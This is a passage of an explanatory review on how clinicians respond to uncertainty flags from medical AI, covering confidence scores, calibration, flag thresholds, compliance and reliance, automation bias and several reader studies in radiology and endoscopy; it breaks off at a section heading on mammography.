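# How clinicians behave when medical AI marks its own uncertainty

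## What an uncertainty flag is and the four kinds of case it creates

An uncertainty flag marks a case where a medical AI system's output may be unreliable. These systems help clinicians interpret X-rays, mammograms, MRI scans and patient records by suggesting a diagnosis, outlining a lesion or estimating a risk. The clinician then decides what to do. Every system makes some errors, and a wrong output usually looks the same on screen as a correct one. Developers add flags to direct clinicians' attention to the cases where an error is most likely.

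Clinicians have noticed when an uncertainty warning is missing. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) held interviews and focus groups with 11 physicians at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know."

### From confidence score to flag

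An uncertainty flag is based on a confidence score, the AI's estimate of how likely its output on a case is to be right. Suppose a system estimates a 97% probability that a radiograph shows a fracture. It reports a fracture with 97% confidence. If it estimates 3%, it reports no fracture, also with 97% confidence. If it estimates 52%, it reports a fracture with only 52% confidence. Many products display a suspicion score instead, which measures how likely disease is. For example, the commercial mammography tool in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a prompt on any region that scores 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt marks a possible cancer but doesn't indicate how far the reader can trust it.

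Some systems measure uncertainty by entropy instead. If the AI gives "yes" a probability of *p* on a yes/no question, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It equals 1 when both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 when *p* is 90%, and 0 when one answer has all the probability, so high entropy means low confidence.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, built a flag of this kind for an AI that outlines lesions on MRI scans. They ran each scan through the network 30 times, switching off randomly chosen parts of the network each time, and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities at every pixel. They averaged the entropy over the scan to get one figure per patient, between 0 and 1. They called an outline unreliable if its overlap with a radiologist's outline fell below 0.80 on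 a scale from 0 to 1. An entropy of 0.52 best separated reliable from unreliable outlines in the data they had set aside for tuning, so any case above 0.52 counts as uncertain.

This cut-off is the flag threshold. If a system scores confidence instead of uncertainty, it flags cases that score below the threshold. On 50 patients from two other hospitals, the system flagged 84.3% of the unreliable outlines and missed about one in six. Of the outlines it did not flag, 89.5% were reliable. Fifty patients is a small sample for such figures. Duan and colleagues also warn that the value 0.52 applies only to their network and type of scan, and that a hospital with different scanners would have to set its own.

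Setting the threshold is partly a choice about which mistakes matter. Duan and colleagues maximised the share of unreliable outlines flagged plus the share of reliable outlines left alone, which gives a percentage point of either equal weight. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, aimed to raise radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detect) without lowering their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly clear). They set two thresholds on the AI's output. Exams below the lower threshold counted as confidently normal, and exams above the upper one counted as confidently suspicious. For exams between the two, the radiologist's decision stood.

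On exams from two screening sites not used in development, the AI alone did worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2%. The combination did better than the radiologist, by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, so the confidence score was evidently useful for deciding when to trust the AI. However, this was a simulation on past exams, and it assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output and read the uncertain exams as they had without AI. Leibig and colleagues stated this assumption openly and made it to avoid guessing how people and AI interact. In everyday use, the effect of a flag depends on that interaction, because the clinician sees the flag and makes the final decision on every case.

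An uncertainty flag can take several forms on the screen. The simplest is a "low confidence" label next to the output. If the system shows a percentage instead, the clinician has to decide whether 70% is low. A list of several diagnoses with similar probabilities also signals uncertainty, without a label. Duan and colleagues laid a coloured map over the image to show where the outline was doubtful. Some systems withhold the output and display "no prediction", while others tag only the confident cases, so a missing tag is the warning.

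In all these forms the uncertainty is in the AI's output, but papers do not always use the word that way. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the "uncertain cases" are mammograms the radiologist was unsure about, regardless of the AI's score.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If an AI is well calibrated, then 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort outputs into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of outputs in it:

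ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

Good calibration matters most when the clinician sees the confidence number itself, since a displayed "90%" misleads if only 70% of such outputs are right. A flag needs a good ranking, in which wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. Good calibration is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a useful flag. An AI that is right on 90% of cases and attaches 90% confidence to each of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its successes. An AI that overstates its confidence throughout can still support a good flag if it ranks its outputs well and the people who set the threshold look at observed errors instead of taking the scores at face value. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the rank correlation between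 uncertainty and the rate of wrongly labelled pixels was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two put everything in the same order.

### How researchers test clinicians

Most evidence on how clinicians respond to uncertainty flags comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Researchers score their answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis taken as correct. Ahmadinejad and colleagues, for example, used 600 screening exams, with pathology and at least two years of follow-up as the reference standard. Cancer was present in 120 of them, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Researchers often enrich case sets this way because readers would otherwise see too few cancers for researchers to measure how well they detect them. But readers may behave differently when one in five patients has cancer.

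The choice of comparison matters even more, because isolating the effect of a flag requires using the same AI in both conditions. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), five physicians read 82 radiographs unaided and then, four weeks later, read them again with the AI's boxes and confidence scores laid over the images. Any change in accuracy could therefore come from the AI's advice, its scores or both. Duan and colleagues used the same AI in both conditions. Each of their nine physicians saw 30 cases, half with the AI's outline alone and half with an uncertainty map added. But they recorded only trust, quality ratings and review time, and the physicians made no diagnoses that could be scored as right or wrong.

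### The four kinds of case

A case is either flagged or unflagged, and the AI's output for it is either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI gets 900 right and flags 200. It is wrong on 70 of the flagged cases and 30 of the unflagged cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 770 | 30 | 800 |
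| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the 70 cases where the AI is wrong and the flag is present, a good reader looks harder, sets the output aside and reaches the right diagnosis, if necessary by asking for more information. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. Their model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty score of 0.916, and traced the largest part of that uncertainty to the field "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that a yes or no was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes.

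The good reader should also take an extra look at the 130 flagged cases where the AI is right, but will end up agreeing with the output, so the extra look takes time without improving the answer. The flag can also do harm if the reader treats it as a reason to discard a correct answer.

AI assistance can save effort on the 770 unflagged cases with correct outputs. A good reader reads the case as usual, accepts the output and moves on. The remaining 30 unflagged cases are confident errors, where the output is wrong. A good reader notices, without a warning, that the output does not fit the image or the patient's history, and overrules it.

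Two rates describe most of what clinicians do in these cases. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs for which the clinician still reaches the right answer, and the wrongful override rate is the share of right AI outputs for which the clinician reaches a wrong one. Researchers can compute both rates separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

A clinician can see which row of the table a case belongs to, flagged or unflagged, but not whether the output is correct. The 30 confident errors look the same on the screen as the 770 correct unflagged outputs, so clinicians can't be sceptical about those errors alone. They can only have one habit for flagged cases and another for unflagged ones. In the example, a flagged output is wrong 35% of the time and an unflagged output 3.75% of the time (30 out of 800), so a flagged output is about nine times as likely to be wrong. It is sensible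 to spend more time on flagged cases and to relax somewhat on unflagged ones, but it is hard to judge how much to relax, since 30 patients still have a wrong output without a flag.

Few experiments include all four kinds of case. Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts about nine images of blood cells, each shown with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. This is a reason to be wary of relying on scores alone, but it is hard to conclude more from it. The figure combines wrong predictions with high and low uncertainty, and the study had no comparison without scores. It also had no image that paired a right prediction with high uncertainty, so it could not measure the harm of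 a needless warning.

### Moving the threshold

The number of flags in the example, 200, depends on the confidence threshold. A higher threshold means the AI must be more confident to leave a case unflagged, so it produces more flags and fewer confident errors. The table continues the hypothetical example with other thresholds for the same AI and the same 1,000 cases.

| Cases flagged | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Confident errors | Unflagged outputs that are wrong |
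|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 6.5% |
| 200 | 70 | 130 | 30 | 3.75% |
| 400 | 88 | 312 | 12 | 2.0% |
| 600 | 96 | 504 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | none left |

As the system flags more cases, each additional error it catches comes with more needless flags. Going from 80 flags to 200 catches 30 more errors but adds 90 needless flags, or three per error. The ratio rises to about ten needless flags per error between 200 and 400 flags, and to 24 between 400 and 600. Catching the last four errors requires flagging every case, which adds 99 needless flags per error and means that a flag no longer distinguishes one case from another.

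Catching the last confident errors requires flagging many more cases because even highly confident outputs have some chance of being wrong. For a well-calibrated AI, the expected number of confident errors is the sum of (1 − confidence) over all unflagged cases. Four hundred unflagged cases at 99% confidence should contain about four errors, and the sum reaches zero only if every unflagged output has a confidence of exactly 100%. A threshold set just above the most confident error in a past set of cases would have flagged every error in that set, but a future error could still score above it.

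Poor calibration makes the problem worse, especially with patients unlike those in the training data. Wang and colleagues tested this with retinal scans showing diseases their model had not been trained to recognize. They measured how often a method gave such a scan a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, which would happen half the time by chance. Entropy, the measure in the formula above, scored 0.386, so the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar diseases than about the ones it knew. The method that Wang and colleagues propose scored 0.977 on the same test, though developers may not test their own method as rigorously as others would.

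They also report the error rate among confident outputs, defined as those with uncertainty below 0.1 on a normalised scale. For their method, it ranged from 0.3% to 2.0% across four datasets. In the lung cancer dataset the rate was 0.8%, but only 1.9% of the people in it had lung cancer, so a model that called everyone healthy would have been wrong about only 1.9% of them. Even a small percentage of wrong outputs among unflagged cases can therefore include a large share of the patients who are ill.

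### Compliance and reliance

Researchers studying alarms in cockpits and control rooms used the same four combinations long before medical AI had flags. An alarm can be true or false, and the absence of an alarm can be correct or can be a miss, meaning that a failure went undetected. An uncertainty flag is meant to detect the AI's own errors, so a flag on a correct output is a false alarm, and a confident error, meaning a wrong output with no flag, is a miss.

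The central distinction in this research comes from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, gave students a visual detection task that resembled the control of a production plant, along with a warning light of varying quality. The students partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, yet went on responding to worthless ones until the end. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, developed them into a general framework. Compliance is how a person responds when the warning is on. Reliance is how a person responds when it is off. Applied to flags, compliance means treating a flagged output as doubtful and examining the case afresh, and reliance means treating an unflagged output as sound. (Some writers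 use "compliance" for following the AI's advice. Complying with an uncertainty flag means close to the opposite.)

Some reliance on automation is reasonable, but too much becomes complacency, which means checking cases less when the automation raises no warning. Automation bias is the wider tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can also occur on flagged cases, if the clinician sees the flag and accepts the output anyway. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an example from a study of 60 mammograms. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists who worked without it had a sensitivity 32% higher than those who used it.

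If compliance and reliance were independent, designers could deal with them separately, because false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) found roughly that pattern in two simulated drone-flying experiments with 32 and 24 participants, and called compliance and reliance "relatively independent". *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reported a harder test, in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no help, some had a perfect alarm, and the others had an alarm prone either to false alarms (32 of its 72 alarms were false) or to misses (32 of its 72 silences were misses).

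False alarms reduced compliance, a pattern known as the "cry wolf" effect. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect one, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were watching the gauge when they had no need to, which means false alarms had reduced reliance too. One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people come to regard the whole system as error-prone and stop distinguishing between its kinds of error.

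A later study suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer while an imperfect alert monitored for other aircraft on a collision course. Between their two experiments, they made the alert more sensitive, which cut its misses from 10 to 4 and raised its false alarms from 10 to 16. The pilots complied less readily with the more sensitive alert but steered better, as one would expect if they relied more on its silence. The two studies' results may well be compatible. False alarms were far more frequent in the earlier study, which compared its alarm with a perfect one, whereas Wickens and Colcombe started with an alert that missed many conflicts.

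For uncertainty flags, the proportions are different again. In the 1,000-case example, 130 of the 200 flags are false alarms, a higher share than in either laboratory. A high share is hard to avoid when the AI is good, because an AI that makes only 100 errors cannot raise 200 flags without at least 100 of them being false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe describe the same difficulty with rare hazards in air traffic control, where in some systems well over half the alarms may be false. The error rate when there is no alarm or flag differs even more. In one group of students, 44% of the alarm's silences were missed failures. These students knew in advance that the alarm was prone to misses, and they went along with only 5% of them. In the 1,000-case example, unflagged outputs are wrong 3.75% of the time, which gives a clinician far less reason to keep looking.

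The participants in these experiments were students and pilots who watched gauges and traffic displays, so the results don't establish how radiologists behave. The experiments do show that researchers need to measure whether clinicians look harder at flagged cases and catch the AI's errors without rejecting its correct answers, and whether they still check unflagged cases enough to catch its confident errors. A study of flagged cases alone can miss part of the effect of flagging, because the number of flags clinicians see may also change how they treat unflagged cases.

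## Whether flags bring extra scrutiny or only cost time

Reading time is the easiest response to measure, because hospital software already logs when a radiologist opens a case and files the report. But longer reading times on flagged cases don't show that the flag made clinicians examine the image more closely. They may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the AI. Flagged cases would probably take longer even if nobody saw the flag, because AI systems tend to be unsure about faint lesions, poor images and unusual anatomy, which slow people down too.

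To rule out case difficulty as the explanation, researchers have to time the same case with and without the flag and keep the AI's output the same. They can show each reader the case twice, several weeks apart so that memory fades, with half the readers seeing the flag the first time and half the second. Or they can show the flag to a random half of the readers. In both designs, the difficulty of the case is the same with and without the flag, so any difference in time is an effect of the flag. Readers could still be spending extra time on inspection, hesitation or both.

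To tell inspection from hesitation, researchers need a record of what the reader did. An eye tracker, which researchers have used with mammograms, shows whether the extra seconds went to the doubtful region, the rest of the image or the warning. CT and MRI readers scroll through a stack of slices, and the viewing software can log which slices they opened and whether they went back to any. But a radiologist can look at a tumour and dismiss it, so researchers also need the readers' answers to compute the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

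Clinicians' answers can reveal effects that their reading times would miss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The scans had no uncertainty flags, but repeating the comparison with flags would show whether they protect inexperienced readers from such errors.

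Clinicians may also check an AI's outputs without being prompted by a flag. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that radiologists seemed to double-check both the positive and negative suggestions of an AI, which took time. Flags could lead clinicians to check doubtful cases more, or to stop checking the others.

### Chest radiographs and head CT scans

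An earlier study of routine hospital work suggests how much the case itself can lengthen reading time. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital over four months of 2021. A commercial AI gave every chest radiograph an abnormality score from 0 to 100. The score measures suspicion, so a 95 means the AI is confident that it has found something. The radiologists could see the AI's results for two of the months but not for the other two.

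Reading times rose by 0.089 seconds per point of the score when the radiologists could see it, or about nine seconds between the lowest and highest scores. Times still rose by 0.064 seconds per point when the score was hidden, so roughly 70% of the increase had nothing to do with seeing the AI's results. High-scoring films presumably show more disease, which takes longer to assess and describe in the report.

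The average times suggest that the remaining 30%, the steepening of the slope when the score was visible, came mainly from radiologists speeding up on low-scoring films rather than from extra scrutiny of suspicious ones. When the AI found nothing, radiologists took 10.8 seconds with its results visible and 13.1 seconds with them hidden. When it found an abnormality, they took 18.6 seconds with its results visible and 18.4 seconds with them hidden, a difference well within chance.

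But the two periods contained different films. The AI found abnormalities in 37.4% of films when its results were visible and in 44.5% when they were hidden, and Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the scores on the worklist to pick out easy films. The researchers also excluded 2,472 readings, more than a tenth of the total, as outliers for lasting too long. This removes readings interrupted by phone calls and the like, but it would also remove those in which a radiologist studied a film at length. Reading times from the German breast screening programme, where the AI tags the cases it classifies with confidence, also come from different sets of cases.

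Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Faster and Better*, avoided this problem by timing the same cases twice. Four neuroradiologists read 80 head CT scans with and without AI, four weeks apart, and two of them started with the AI. The AI scored each scan by how far it departed from a set of normal brains. It labelled low-scoring scans "normal" in green, high-scoring scans "pathological" in red, and those in between "inconclusive" in white. The inconclusive label gave no verdict, so the radiologists had no doubtful answer to check. All 20 inconclusive scans were normal, and the AI was right about the other 60.

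The table shows average reading times by label. Finck and colleagues do not report the first row, but it can be calculated from their averages for all 40 normal scans (59.6 seconds without AI and 46.3 with it) and for the 20 inconclusive ones.

| Scan and AI label | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, labelled "normal" | about 63 s | about 37 s |
| Normal, labelled "inconclusive" | 56.3 s | 55.5 s |
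| Pathological, labelled "pathological" | 70.3 s | 63.3 s |

Radiologists spent as long on scans labeled white (inconclusive) as they did without AI, and about 26 seconds less on each scan labeled green (middle column). The white label therefore did not bring extra scrutiny, even though radiologists spent 18 seconds longer on a normal scan when its label was white instead of green (right-hand column).

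The study can't show whether it was safe to save those 26 seconds, because the AI made no errors on the scans it labelled normal. The radiologists also knew that the researchers were timing them, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

### The spinal tuberculosis study

The 2026 study by Duan and colleagues is a more direct test, because only the coloured uncertainty map differed between the two conditions. The researchers chose 30 MRI scans, ten each with good, middling and poor outlines. Three residents, three attending physicians and three associate chief physicians made 270 evaluations in all.

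The physicians took an average of 38.6 seconds per scan with the map and 45.2 seconds without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.1 to 12.1 seconds). Their trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their rating of its quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7.

Duan and colleagues call this a crossover design, with at least seven days between sessions. But judging every scan both with and without the map would have taken 540 evaluations, so each physician apparently saw each scan only once, and the two sets of times come from different scans. The researchers balanced the two sets of scans for lesion size, lesion location and hospital, but their statistical model accounted only for differences between physicians, not between scans. If all nine physicians used the map on the same scans, a few difficult scans in one set could explain part of the 6.6-second difference.

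If the map did save time, it could have done so in two ways. Physicians may have directed their attention better, going straight to the doubtful stretch of the outline instead of following the whole border. Or they may have checked less, taking the areas without a warning colour as approved. Either should make reviews faster and raise trust, but physicians who check less should also miss more of the errors that the map leaves unmarked.

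The study did not measure whether physicians detected errors. Its "alert accuracy" of 80% means only that the map highlighted the region the AI got wrong in four of the five scans where the AI had clearly failed. Duan and colleagues write that the map enabled clinicians to focus on suspicious areas "rather than blindly trusting outputs", which goes further than their data.

The ratings give some reason to worry about reduced checking. The map does not change the outline, and a third of the outlines were poor. Physicians who used the map to find faults should have rated those outlines lower, yet the average rating rose. Ratings may have fallen for poor outlines and risen by more for good ones, but the published results do not separate the two. Trust rose most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 among associate chief physicians. There were only three physicians at each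 rank, so this could easily reflect individual differences. If the effect is real, the map raised trust most among the physicians who are probably least able to spot an error without it.

Duan and colleagues suggest that hospitals could send scans below the system's uncertainty threshold on to automated measurement and surgical planning, while scans above it would wait for a senior physician. In their test, about one in ten outlines below the threshold was unreliable.

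### When most flags prove needless

Clinicians who see flags every day also learn how often the flags matter. In the spinal tuberculosis study, 71.2% of flagged outlines were unreliable. The share was that high partly because the AI did badly on many scans. The published figures imply that more than a third of all outlines were unreliable. With a better AI, a smaller share of flagged cases will usually turn out to be wrong. In the 1,000-case example, a clinician who rechecks every flagged case finds nothing wrong about two times out of three, and may then stop rechecking.

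Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this loss of response in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system warned them of faulty containers. The researchers varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, 56 students could only act on an alarm or ignore it. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, they acted on almost all of them. When 10% were true, they acted on about 16% by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was reasonable, since a person who can't tell true alarms from false ones makes the fewest mistakes by ignoring a system that is usually wrong.

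The second experiment gave 80 students a way to check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. The loss of response almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, checking was by far the most common response, and no student ignored nearly all the alarms. The pattern hardly changed in a third experiment, where each check took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, extra work from other tasks did change the pattern.

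The students got less done in the other task because of this diligence. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment, when they could not check. Manzey and colleagues call this a kind of "over-checking". The students also took more care to avoid missing a fault than to avoid repairing a sound container, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

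Clinicians are more like the students who could check, because they can always go back to the image. This suggests that frequent flags may slow clinicians down first and reduce their attention only later or under heavy workload. But checking in the experiment always gave the right answer, whereas a second look at a faint shadow may leave a radiologist as unsure as before. The students also worked for less than an hour, so they could not grow tired of the alarms over months, as a radiologist might.

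Clinical evidence is thin. A PubMed search for studies from 2025 onward found no experiment that varied how often a medical AI flags its own output, though a single search could have missed some. The nearest recent evidence concerns alerts for disease rather than uncertainty. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about software that warns of bleeding in the skull. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether these radiologists had begun to look less carefully when an alert appeared.

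### Graded alarms and changing confidence

One way to keep people responding is to distinguish strong warnings from weak ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such "likelihood alarms" in 1988. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested them with 60 participants in a similar simulated plant. Half the participants had an ordinary alarm, which went off for 68 of every 100 containers. The others had a graded system that went off equally often but split its alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 much less certain amber warnings. In each group, half the participants could check the container before deciding.

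Participants who couldn't check acted on about two thirds of the ordinary alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. Participants who could check did so for 92% of the ordinary alarms. Those with the graded system checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on most of the other red alarms straight away. Among participants who could check, the ordinary and graded groups made equally few errors, but the graded group got more of their other work done.

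A plant operator can save time by responding to a red alarm with a repair, without looking at the container first, but a clinician who sees that a medical AI's output is very doubtful still has to examine the patient's images to find the right answer. Graded uncertainty flags would have to save time by letting clinicians look more briefly at mildly doubtful cases. That is risky because the participants who could not check ignored most of the amber warnings, and some of those were true.

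Other results on graded alarms are mixed. Wiczorek and Manzey note that Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit only under high workload, in an experiment with four participants. Colcombe compared two-level and three-level alerts in four experiments with a cockpit traffic display. Lowering the alert threshold made people worse at a simultaneous steering or memory task, and the extra level did not undo this harm. Grading may help people choose among warnings, but it doesn't remove the harm of having too many.

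A system can instead display its confidence continuously. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw its confidence change as they flew. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

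This experiment comes close to the comparison most medical studies lack, because both groups had the same aid and the researchers measured mistakes as well as opinions. The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, so they apparently kept watching the results after acting on the advice. They could do so because they soon saw from the aircraft's behavior whether they had chosen correctly, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong output may not find out for months, if at all.

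## How clinicians weigh advice that carries a confidence level

A clinician who sees the AI's confidence must still decide how much weight to give its answer. Ideally, the clinician first forms their own view, then moves toward the AI's answer by an amount that depends on how reliable each of them is on that case. The shift should be large when the AI's confidence is high and the clinician is unsure, and very small when the AI's confidence is low and the clinician is confident.

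Most of the research on whether clinicians do this used AI systems from before 2025, and none of the studies below compared the same AI with and without an uncertainty flag. Participants instead saw percentages or a display of the AI's uncertainty. The results are still relevant to flags because a flag is a confidence score reduced to two values.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the ideal move. It is simplest in odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose a radiologist thinks a breast lesion has a 60% chance of being cancer, which makes the odds 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. An AI then classifies the lesion as cancer with 95% confidence. If the AI is well calibrated and half of such lesions are cancer, this output is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for a cancer as for a benign lesion.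 That factor is the likelihood ratio, and the radiologist multiplies the odds by it:

1.5 × 19 = 28.5, which is a probability of 28.5 / 29.5, or about 97%.

If the AI gives the same answer with 65% confidence, the likelihood ratio is only 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. The odds rise to 2.79 and the probability to 74%. The table adds a second radiologist, who starts at 90%, and the cases in which the AI disagrees. (A "benign" output divides the odds by the same factor.)

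| AI output | Radiologist who starts at 60% | Radiologist who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 95% confidence | 97% | 99% |
| Cancer, 65% confidence | 74% | 94% |
| Benign, 65% confidence | 45% | 83% |
| Benign, 95% confidence | 7% | 32% |

A "benign" output at 65% confidence leaves the first radiologist close to undecided and hardly affects the second. At 95%, it should make both doubt that the lesion is cancer.

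These figures assume that the AI's output is unrelated to what the radiologist saw, both among cancerous lesions and among benign ones. This is unlikely to be quite true when both examine the same image. If a ragged edge made the radiologist suspicious and also raised the AI's score, the AI's agreement partly repeats evidence the radiologist has already counted, and 97% is too high.

The example also assumes that half the lesions are cancer. In general, the likelihood ratio is the AI's odds divided by the odds of disease in the patient group. If 10% of patients have the disease, those odds are 1 to 9, and an AI probability of 40% gives a likelihood ratio of (0.40 / 0.60) × 9 = 6. A probability of 40% looks uncertain, but here it is fairly strong evidence of disease. Few clinicians are likely to do this calculation while reading a scan.

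### Endoscopists and a wavering label

Clinicians may still approximate the rule by intuition. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, tested this with 21 endoscopists, ten of them experts. The endoscopists watched 504 short videos from real colonoscopies, each showing one growth in the bowel, and decided whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. The reference standard was laboratory examination of the tissue.

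In the first session, the AI only drew a box around the growth. In the second, at least two weeks later, the endoscopists saw the same videos with a label that could switch from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no-prediction" and "analyzing". They had to infer the AI's confidence, and did so from how steadily the label stayed on one diagnosis and how often "no-prediction" appeared. For each video they rated their own confidence and, in the second session, the AI's.

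The table compares the second session with the first. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome became more likely with the AI's label, and one below 1 means it became less likely.

| Outcome | All endoscopists (95% confidence interval) | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis as the AI | 3.05 (2.76–3.39) | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| Right diagnosis, all growths | 1.39 (1.28–1.51) | 1.15 | 1.61 |
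| Right diagnosis where the AI was right | 3.48 (3.07–3.98) | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Right diagnosis where the AI was wrong | 0.54 (0.48–0.62) | 0.45 | 0.63 |

For an endoscopist who is right 60% of the time unaided, the odds ratio of 3.48 for correct advice would raise accuracy to 84%, and the ratio of 0.54 for incorrect advice would lower it to 45%. Correct advice therefore helped more than incorrect advice hurt, and it was also far more common. Overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

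Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopist and AI together outperformed either alone. Whether the pair beat the AI alone depends on how the AI's undecided outputs are scored. When its labels were read automatically, the AI's accuracy was 79.3% with those outputs counted as errors and 84.5% with them left out.

The endoscopists judged the AI's confidence fairly well, and their decisions closely followed those judgments. The last column below covers growths where the endoscopist disagreed with the AI's answer in the first session.

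| AI confidence, as the endoscopist perceived it | AI was right | Endoscopist switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Low | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 90.9% | 88.8% |

The endoscopists' own confidence had much less effect on whether they switched. Those who had been very confident in the first session still switched 59.8% of the time, against 70.3% for those with very low confidence. Yet their confidence was almost as good a guide to accuracy as the AI's, since they had been right on 64.4% of the growths they rated with very low confidence and 85.3% of those they rated with very high confidence. They gave their own confidence less weight than a Bayesian would have, though they seem to have paid close attention to the AI's uncertainty.

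The timing of the ratings may also contribute to the contrast. The endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session in which they gave their final diagnosis, but had rated their own at least two weeks earlier. Someone who has just decided to follow the AI may rate it as confident because of that decision. So the 61-point gap between the lowest and highest switching rates probably overstates the effect of the AI's confidence.

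The unaided session also always came first, so the endoscopists had practised on every video before they saw the AI's label, though they hadn't learned the right answers. Some of the rise in accuracy could come from that practice. People also change their minds on a second reading without help, so some disagreements with the AI would have disappeared anyway. But the label clearly influenced the endoscopists, because practice can't easily explain why they did worse on the growths that the AI got wrong.

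Wrong advice reduced the experts' accuracy more than the non-experts'. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts were more willing to accept a false diagnosis of adenoma because missing a real one is the worse mistake. In support of this, the experts became better at detecting adenomas in the second session but not at recognising harmless growths.

### A percentage and a heatmap in mammography

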